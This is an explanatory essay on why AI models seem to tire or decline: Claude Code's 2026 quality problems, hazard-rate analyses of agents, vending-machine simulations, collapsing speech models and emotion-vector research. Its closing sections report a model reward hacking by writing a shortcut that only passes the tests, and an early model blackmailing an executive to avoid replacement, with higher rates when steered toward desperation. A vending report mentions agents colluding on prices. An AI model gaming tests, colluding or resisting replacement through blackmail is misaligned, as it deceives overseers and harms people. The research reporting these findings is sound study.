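In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code made similar complaints. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes a Reddit post that called the model lazy, ignorant and myopic. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that Claude was reasoning less, giving up earlier, and editing code before reading enough of it.

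Three weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The weights had not changed, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
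| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Word limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

**Lower effort.** At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. Claude Code showed users a notice about the change, and most kept the new setting. Some missed the notice. One user on the forum Hacker News wrote that they learned of the change only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work.

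A lower effort setting is the closest a model comes to literal laziness, because the model does less work on each task, but a user could reverse it immediately by typing "/effort high".

That command didn't always help. Since February, Opus 4.6 had also set its own amount of reasoning for each turn. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, read five transcripts from a user who had kept the effort setting on high throughout. On the turns where Claude had made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. Five transcripts from one user are not much evidence, but they suggest a cause of "laziness" missing from Anthropic's list of three.

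Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. After an hour without activity, the stored computation for the conversation has expired, so the next message costs more. Anthropic decided to save users some of that cost by removing old reasoning once, when they returned.

A bug made the program delete Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Each deletion also changed the text, so the stored computation no longer matched it and couldn't be reused, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

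The forgetfulness therefore appeared after a break. Developers who returned from a long lunch found that the model repeated itself and lost track of its plan, which didn't happen to those who worked straight through the afternoon. If fatigue were the cause, the model should have done worse after continuous work and better after a break. Long breaks are common. Willison (2026) had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's report, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recent ones.

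Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write a lot. According to Anthropic, this makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final reply. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit hurt the code, but shorter notes between steps may have left the model with less information to use in later steps.

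A different human term fits each of these changes fairly well. Low effort looks like laziness, lost reasoning like absent-mindedness, and a word limit like a curt mood. A tired person might show all three, which is presumably why one word seemed to cover them. But the remedies differed. Users could raise the effort to fix the first problem and start a new session to fix the second, while Anthropic had to edit the system prompt to fix the third.

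### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic had seen the small loss from lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. It missed the other two problems. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's staff often used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

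Several weeks of testing the word limit had shown no loss. Anthropic found the drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt to see what each one did. Small losses are hard to detect. If a change lowers a model's success rate from 60% to 57%, a tester needs about 4,200 separate attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A developer who gives the model 20 tasks each working day would need ten months per version. A user who was sure of having felt the word limit within its four days was therefore probably reacting to something else, unless the limit hurt their kind of work far more than the evaluation suggests.

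Outside trackers also have difficulty telling a real decline from chance variation. One tracker apparently ran 50 coding tasks once a day. At a success rate of 60%, such a score can be 14 points too high or too low by chance. A co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In a discussion of the tracker in January 2026, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team confirmed that a fault introduced on 26 January had affected Claude Code until Anthropic reversed it two days later.

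User complaints helped reveal some of what the tests missed. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and says it could find and fix the problems because people sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. Engineers can do little with "Claude is lazy," but "Claude forgot its plan after I came back from lunch" would have led them almost directly to the bug.

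### Suspicions of a secret downgrade

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that many users thought Anthropic had deliberately weakened, or "nerfed", Claude to save computing power. Their suspicion had some basis, because in late March Anthropic had begun counting usage during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits, and said that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and several users said they felt "gaslit".

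Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights even if the product gets worse, and Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort. It says it wanted to reduce delays, and Cherny also mentioned complaints about token use. Less reasoning does save computing power, but no published evidence shows that a shortage of computing power was the real reason.

Some of the public evidence for a downgrade was weak. On 12 April a testing group called BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test, which it took as proof. But according to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By 12 April Anthropic had already reversed the lower effort and fixed the deletion bug, and it had not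 yet added the word limit, so none of the three known changes can explain a real drop on that day, at least for people who had installed the updates.

Laurenzo's analysis was stronger but also flawed. The report, which Claude had written, put the fall in reasoning at about 67% by late February, before the default effort changed. Cherny, replying as bcherny, wrote that a recent update had hidden the reasoning from users and from the stored session files without reducing it, so an analysis of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He agreed that the lower default and the option for the model to choose how much to reason were real changes that would have affected what Laurenzo saw. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms in the report match Anthropic's three causes fairly closely. Laurenzo was therefore right about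 the decline, even if the 67% figure is unreliable.

### How often hosted models change

People have argued about such declines since at least 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 also improved at questions that require several facts. One would expect such mixed results from retraining, whereas a tired model should have become worse at every task.

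The study compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had labeled as different, but later writers often misdescribe it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change". The original study also found more formatting mistakes in the June code, so part of that drop may reflect how the model presented its code. At the time, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem.

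Researchers have since found ways to watch for unannounced changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24 and flagged only very large jumps. In their laboratory tests, comparing such averages could reveal a single step of additional training.

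They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. None were in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked, and 34 were in open models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect that a model has changed but not whether its answers are better or worse. It would also have missed all three faults in Claude Code, because a request sent directly to the model bypasses the program where the faults were.

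Some changes affect behavior in ways users would care about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

### When the users change

A model can also seem to decline because people expect more of it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this with 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can choose the better answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. Every vote in the analysis was on a pair of models whose versions never changed.

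They describe a vote with a simple rule. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ the lowest quality the voter accepts. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Suppose two models give answers that deserve 6 and 7 out of 10. A voter with a standard of 5 picks the second, while a voter with a standard of 8 rejects both but would still prefer the second if they had to choose. Rising standards should therefore produce more rejections without changing which model people prefer.

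The votes fit this prediction. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

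Harder questions could have the same effect, and the researchers could not read the prompts. They did have labels for features such as complexity and required knowledge, and the rise remained after they controlled for these. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Still, Chen and colleagues have good evidence that a model can lose approval without changing.

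Users can suspect a decline before one happens. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, partly because of a real fault that Anthropic acknowledged. But at the release, one user had already advised others to "screenshot and save everything" as proof for when Anthropic would quietly make the model worse.

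Rising standards can't explain everything that happened in the spring of 2026. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, six weeks would add less than three points to the share of rejected answers, which is too gradual for a tool that seemed fine one week and unusable the next. Over a year, the same rate adds about 20 points. A sudden drop is therefore more likely to come from a change in the service, while a slow decline over many months may well come from the user's rising standards. Saved answers can help tell the two causes apart, because the voters' side-by-side comparisons stayed stable while their standards rose. A user who compares last year's answer with today's, without knowing which is which, may find them equally good.

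## Do AI agents fail more often the longer they work?

Fatigue explanations are usually about a single long job, in which the agent supposedly wears down as it works, whereas a change to the service affects new conversations as well as old ones. If agents do wear down, one that has made no mistakes by the fourth hour should be more likely to make one in the next few minutes than it was in the first few.

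Statisticians call this quantity the *hazard rate*: the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. A standard formula gives the chance of reaching time $t$ without a failure:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/L)^k}$$

Here $L$ sets the time scale and $k$ determines how the hazard changes. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. If $k$ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out and should for a worker who tires. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early period is less likely to fail in the next moment than it was at the start.

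Suppose that three agents each have a 50% chance of getting through one hour of work.

| Chance of success | k = 1.5 (rising risk) | k = 1 (constant risk) | k = 0.6 (falling risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 14% | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 6% | 20% |
| Second hour, if the first went well | 28% | 50% | 70% |

All three agents do worse on longer jobs, even the one whose risk of failure falls as it works. A longer job gives an agent more chances to fail, just as ten rolls of a die are more likely than two to include a six. A lower success rate on longer jobs is therefore not, by itself, evidence of fatigue. Showing fatigue requires evidence that the second hour is riskier than the first.

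### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this reasoning to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR collected 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, worked out how long each takes a person, and ran AI agents on them.

Ord found that a constant hazard fitted the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord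 considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord explains the higher failure rate on longer tasks without appealing to tiredness. A long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, even if it is just as good on Tuesday.

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* shows that Ord had changed his mind by February 2026. Another analyst had fitted the curve to METR's data without fixing $k$ at 1, and found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. Taken at face value, this means agents become *less* likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of fatigue.

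But the same analysis gave a $k$ of about 0.37 for people. People do get tired, yet their measured risk falls even faster than the machines'. So the measure must reflect something other than fatigue. Ord had suggested in 2025 that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different abilities.

The best choice of curve is also uncertain. METR's curve fits slightly better than this one, and the two differ by a factor of 20 on the length of tasks at which an agent should succeed 99% of the time.

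### Why a falling curve can mislead

In METR's data, $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spent working, which may be far shorter. A task that takes a person four hours may also involve more files and harder decisions from the start than a shorter one. Even a $k$ well above 1 would therefore not show that working had fatigued the agent.

Mixing easy and hard tasks causes a different problem. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 10% risk of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% risk.

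| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks together | Constant 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 34% |

The hourly risk in the "all tasks" column falls from 30% to 24% and then 19% because the hard tasks fail early and the remaining successes come mostly from easy ones. That column alone could mislead a reader into thinking that each task becomes less risky over time. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) describes the same problem in medical research. If an undiscovered gene makes half the patients more vulnerable, those patients die sooner, and the hazard among the survivors falls although nobody's own risk has changed.

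Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how serious it is. Under a standard model of how tasks differ, a fitted $k$ of 0.6 rules out only values below 0.6 within a task. Any higher value, including 1 or 2, can produce exactly the same curve if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. METR's success curves are therefore compatible with agents that become more likely to fail the longer they work.

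Zhao's way around this is to look at repeated attempts at the same task. Two attempts at a one-hour task contain two opening hours, whereas one attempt at a two-hour task contains an opening hour and a later one. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both short attempts should be exactly as likely as succeeding in the long one. If the pair of short attempts succeeds more often, later hours must be riskier. In general, the chance $S_2(t)$ that two attempts at a task of length $t$ both succeed is

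$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

Zhao applied this to models that succeed half the time on tasks of at least 100 minutes. In METR's older data, $k$ was significantly above 1 for all five such models, and in the newer data for nine of the ten. This is the best support in METR's data for the idea that agents do worse as they go on. But the result depends on how METR got the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on, $k$ was significantly above 1 for three of the five older models and none of the ten newer ones.

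### The same steps inside a longer task

Even a $k$ above 1 would show that risk rises within a task only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model gets a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. For example, starting from 3, multiplying by 2 and adding 1 gives 7. The tasks had 24 or 48 steps, and the 24-step tasks were the first halves of the 48-step tasks.

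Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. In a second set of tasks, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one. The model had completed the same 18 steps in both versions, so the work it had already done can't explain the difference.

Most of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. When the model got the long lists but had to compute only 24 values, it did almost as badly as when it had to compute all 48. The loss was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it.

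The risk also rose steeply within the long runs, with an estimated $k$ of about 4. So the pattern a fatigue explanation predicts does occur, at least on this task. Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, and the failure rate fell back to the level of a short task. The weights were the same and the model had no rest. The new task had shorter lists and didn't contain the model's earlier reasoning, and it's unclear from the experiment which of these differences helped. The experiment also used only two small models and no tools, so its results may not apply to agents doing ordinary work.

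*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that the risk of failure per step rises in a task closer to an agent's work. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes by inspecting them one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two and four steps, and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. At the same failure rate per step, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Across Mittal's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last.

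That drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to include steps taken after the first mistake, when a wrong intermediate result can spoil everything that follows, so it isn't a hazard rate (the chance of a first mistake at each step). Mittal attributes the drop to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because agents did worse when their history was cut short, but a shorter history also leaves out information they may need. Some of the paper's arithmetic is also wrong. A reliability of 0.61 per step implies about 2% success over eight steps, not the projected 42%. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old or small by late 2026.

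### Breakdowns in a vending machine business

Most of these tasks would take a person minutes or hours. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents over simulated months. Each agent ran a vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It ordered stock by email, set prices and told a second agent when to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. At every step it received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes.

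Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely, and in one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended. Many also did less and less each day, which looks a lot like exhaustion.

Backlund and Petersson read the records and found that breakdowns usually began with a specific misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had already arrived, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. A person could have waited or checked again later. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude instead declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee kept coming, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

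The researchers also compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but the model kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but took 111 days to fill its memory. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that a full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that writes less per simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and stop selling later. Context length may well have contributed, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. But growing context can't be the whole cause, because Claude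 3.5 Sonnet's context stopped growing seven weeks before its sales stopped.

One run by Gemini 2.0 Flash is especially hard to explain by fatigue. At message 245, the model announced that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was offering to write a screenplay and asking for rescue from "this existential dread". Then, around message 1,081, it noticed the date of an old email, worked out that its products had arrived, had the machine restocked and made some sales. It had been given nothing like a rest in between, only repeated instructions to continue. It recovered when it corrected its mistake about the delivery.

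Researchers now call such episodes meltdowns. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a meltdown as a shift from coherent but incorrect behaviour to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It offers a way to detect meltdowns from the sequence of an agent's tool calls, but leaves their mechanism to future work.

Newer models can keep a business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on price-fixing, rather than collapse, in a year-long simulated contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

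Long-running work is still difficult for current models. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a network of 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. Four earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules for restocking. The models attempted impossible actions, managed their stock badly and failed to turn feedback into better policies. An agent can have all these problems on the first day, so a low final balance doesn't show that it got worse over time.

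### Speech models that collapse within minutes

The best evidence that AI systems can break down simply from running comes from *full-duplex* speech models, which listen and talk at the same time. They produce tokens continuously, even while the other person is speaking, so their context fills up within minutes.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four full-duplex speech models in 90 simulated conversations each, all meant to last ten minutes. Between the first and last minute, the average quality of replies from one model, PersonaPlex, fell from 4.90 to 1.08 on a five-point scale. Another model, Moshi, failed to answer in time in 13% of cases in the eighth minute and 70% in the ninth.

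MiniCPM-o 4.5's typical pause before answering grew from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds, but the answers it did give remained good. Raon-SpeechChat performed steadily for most of the session and then got much worse in the last two or three minutes. A listener would probably say that the models were getting tired, but such different patterns may well have several causes.

The same researchers used these models to produce good long conversations for training. They had each model talk in short segments and started each new segment with a summary of the conversation so far. After a little extra training on these conversations, three models held up much better over ten minutes.

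Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, found out what goes wrong in two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex. Both use a sliding window, which keeps about four minutes of conversation and drops the oldest part as new speech arrives. They never run out of room, but they still collapse. In one example, the model talked normally at first, got stuck on the phrase "you go back to your normal life" after six minutes, fell silent after nine and produced gibberish after 13.

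The researchers traced the silence and gibberish to the loss of one stored entry. When a model processes the start of a conversation, it stores an entry that has nothing before it. As far as the researchers could tell from Moshi's published code, every piece of training material began with such an entry. In a long conversation, the window eventually drops this entry, and the model then has to work without something it always had in training.

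Researchers tested this idea by changing the length of the window. Silence began after about 1.6 window lengths and gibberish after about 2.7, whatever the length. They then kept one early entry permanently in storage. When it was the first entry, no run produced gibberish, but with each of the other entries they tried, at least one run did.

Repetition had a different cause, the self-reinforcing loop also seen in text models. When the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's output several times, it later used the word more often. They therefore combined the permanent first entry with a penalty on recently used words, neither of which required retraining. In replays of up to an hour, the share of runs with gibberish fell from 100% to zero. The share with repetition fell from 65% to zero for Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% for PersonaPlex. Long silences became rare in Moshi but still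 occurred in almost half of PersonaPlex's runs.

These two models come closer to real fatigue than any text chatbot does, because running eventually pushes the first entry out of their window, and they need that entry. But rest wouldn't help them. Given only silence, they still began producing gibberish after about 2.5 window lengths, or roughly ten minutes, because silence pushes out the first entry as fast as talk does.

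### The Fatigue Index

Some researchers have tried to measure fatigue in text models directly. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, presented at a leading machine learning conference, ICML, propose a "Fatigue Index" that software can compute while a model writes. It combines three signals:

- **Attention to the prompt** ($A$): the share of attention that the model's last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
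- **Entropy** ($E$): how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means that it strongly favours a few of them.
- **Drift** ($D$): how far the model's internal state has moved from its state at the end of the prompt.

Each signal becomes a penalty between 0 and 1, written $\phi$, and the index is a weighted sum:

$$FI = 0.40\,\phi_A + 0.35\,\phi_E + 0.25\,\phi_D$$

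The attention penalty is $1 - A$. The drift penalty grows with distance up to a maximum. The entropy penalty is zero inside a "healthy band" from 3.8 to 5.0 and grows outside it. If the prompt gets 10% of the attention and the entropy and drift penalties are 0.5 and 0.6, the weighted penalties add up to an index of 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.15, or about 0.69, which is above the alert threshold of 0.50.

The index detected repetition well when Marwah and colleagues tested it on 27,405 answers written by OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta. Answers with a higher index tended to be more repetitive, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. When one of the most repetitive answers was compared with one of the others, the repetitive one had the higher index 95% to 98% of the time, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

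The index is much less convincing as a measure of fatigue. The answers were at most 120 tokens long, or about 90 words, and most of the rise in the index came within the first five tokens, or about four words, which is too soon for anything like fatigue. Part of this early rise follows from the definition, because drift is zero at the end of the prompt and has to increase as soon as the model writes anything.

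The average index was about 0.82, so the alert would be on for most of a typical answer. The healthy band is also odd, because at an entropy of 3.8 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among at least a dozen equally likely tokens. A model that correctly copies a date from the prompt has much lower entropy, and the index counts this confidence as a symptom.

Repetition was also the main measure of failure, and repetitive text has low entropy, so the index partly predicts something it already measures. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this and say the index doesn't cover factual errors or ignored instructions unless these show up as repetition. Attention to the prompt, the signal with the largest weight, did worse than guessing when they used it alone. The index was also a poor early warning, since its correlation with repetition was only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens.

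All nine models in the study had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and several, such as OPT and Llama 2, were years old. One version of Llama 2 kept producing standard refusals, which the paper calls "safety fatigue". Developers train models to refuse, so "fatigue" is a poor name for this behavior.

The paper calls the "cognitive fatigue" in its title an "intentional analogy" and says that a literal reading could mislead users. Its experiments don't test whether the index rises with the amount of work a model has done before an answer, or falls after a break.

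*Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier demonstration, shows how easily the analogy can suggest a treatment. It lets users apply remedies when the index gets too high, such as inserting the prompt again or raising the temperature. On the single prompt reported, the best remedies lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.31, but the paper gives no score for answer quality. Its healthy band for entropy was 1.5 to 3.0, so a value of 2.5 was healthy in the demonstration but counts as a symptom in the later paper. One remedy, called PAUSE, makes the model write a one-line check of its focus every 30 tokens rather than giving it a rest.

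## Do models have something like moods that changes what they do?

The Fatigue Index mostly detects repetition, so it is weak evidence that models get tired. Mood explanations have better evidence, because researchers can now find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotions, strengthen or weaken those patterns, and measure how the model's behavior changes. If strengthening the pattern for desperation makes a model cheat more often, "it was desperate" may describe a real cause of the cheating.

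### How to find desperation in a list of numbers

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each token. The *emotion vector* for fear is roughly the average activity on the fear stories, minus activity unrelated to emotion.

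If $h$ is the model's activity at some point in a text and $v$ is an emotion vector of length 1, a simple measure of how active the emotion is at that point is

$$a = h \cdot v$$

*Steering* means adding some amount $\alpha$ of the vector to the activity while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Real models use thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activity is (2, 1) and the vector for desperation is (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding the vector with $\alpha$ = 3 changes the activity to (3.8, 3.4) and the reading to 5. A negative $\alpha$ makes the emotion weaker.

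A vector built from stories might just detect emotional words, so the researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. The words stayed the same, so the vectors must have reflected what the dose meant.

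The researchers also gave the model pairs of activities and asked which it preferred. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The activation of the emotion vectors strongly predicted the model's choices, and the model tended to prefer options that activated positive emotions. Steering with a positive emotion while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose it, so the vectors can change the model's preferences.

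### Calm text and desperate cheating

The most important results for overseers came from coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then worked out that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

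The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering experiments on a set of similar tasks showed a causal effect. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased by just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning looked composed and methodical, with no visible signs of stress. This result is a better argument for using emotional vocabulary than any apology or confession in a transcript, because it rests on a measurement rather than on the model's explanation of itself.

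Anthropic also tested an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 in the role of a company's email assistant. The assistant learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, this version resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely blackmails anyone. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that steering the early version toward desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to zero.

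Steering shows that artificially adding desperation can cause a model to cheat, but not how much of the cheating in ordinary use comes from desperation. For ordinary runs, the evidence is that the desperation vector rises and falls when desperation would be expected to.

### A mood that doesn't last

People's moods outlast their causes, so someone who has a bad meeting in the morning may still be short with a colleague after lunch. Anthropic found no such persistent state in Claude. The emotion vectors are mostly local, meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors reflect the character's fear and may go back to reflecting Claude's own situation when the story ends.

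The state can still appear to last. If the context contains six failed tests, the "desperate" vector can become active again on each new attempt. To an observer, this looks like a mood that has built up over the afternoon, but the state should disappear as soon as someone removes the failures from the context.

The study uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior that are modeled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of them. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude feels anything. The study also offers very little support for fatigue explanations. Anthropic expects a model trained on human writing to represent many other psychological and physiological states, and fatigue is presumably one of them. But a model can represent a state without being in it. The "desperate" vector also became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague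 to keep the affair quiet. A fatigue vector would probably respond to a novel about a marathon runner, so finding one wouldn't show that the model was tired.

### Is it emotion or the situation?

Steering with the "desperate" vector clearly changes what Claude does, but it is less clear that the vector represents desperation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe such situations with emotional words, a search for emotion vectors would find some even if the model represented only the situations. In this account, "desperate" roughly means "few options left and no honest solution in sight".

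The choice of 171 emotion words also limits what the method can detect. In the two-number example, if the activity moves from (2, 1) to (2.8, 0.4), the reading for desperation stays at 2. With thousands of numbers, the activity can change in many directions without changing any of the emotion readings, and one of those directions could represent something dangerous.

Peiris' evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. In other tasks, however, desperation, a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated. A vector for paranoia and one for perfectionism, a character trait rather than an emotion, both led the model to stop and think. Peiris argues that both probably shift the model toward treating the situation as calling for care.

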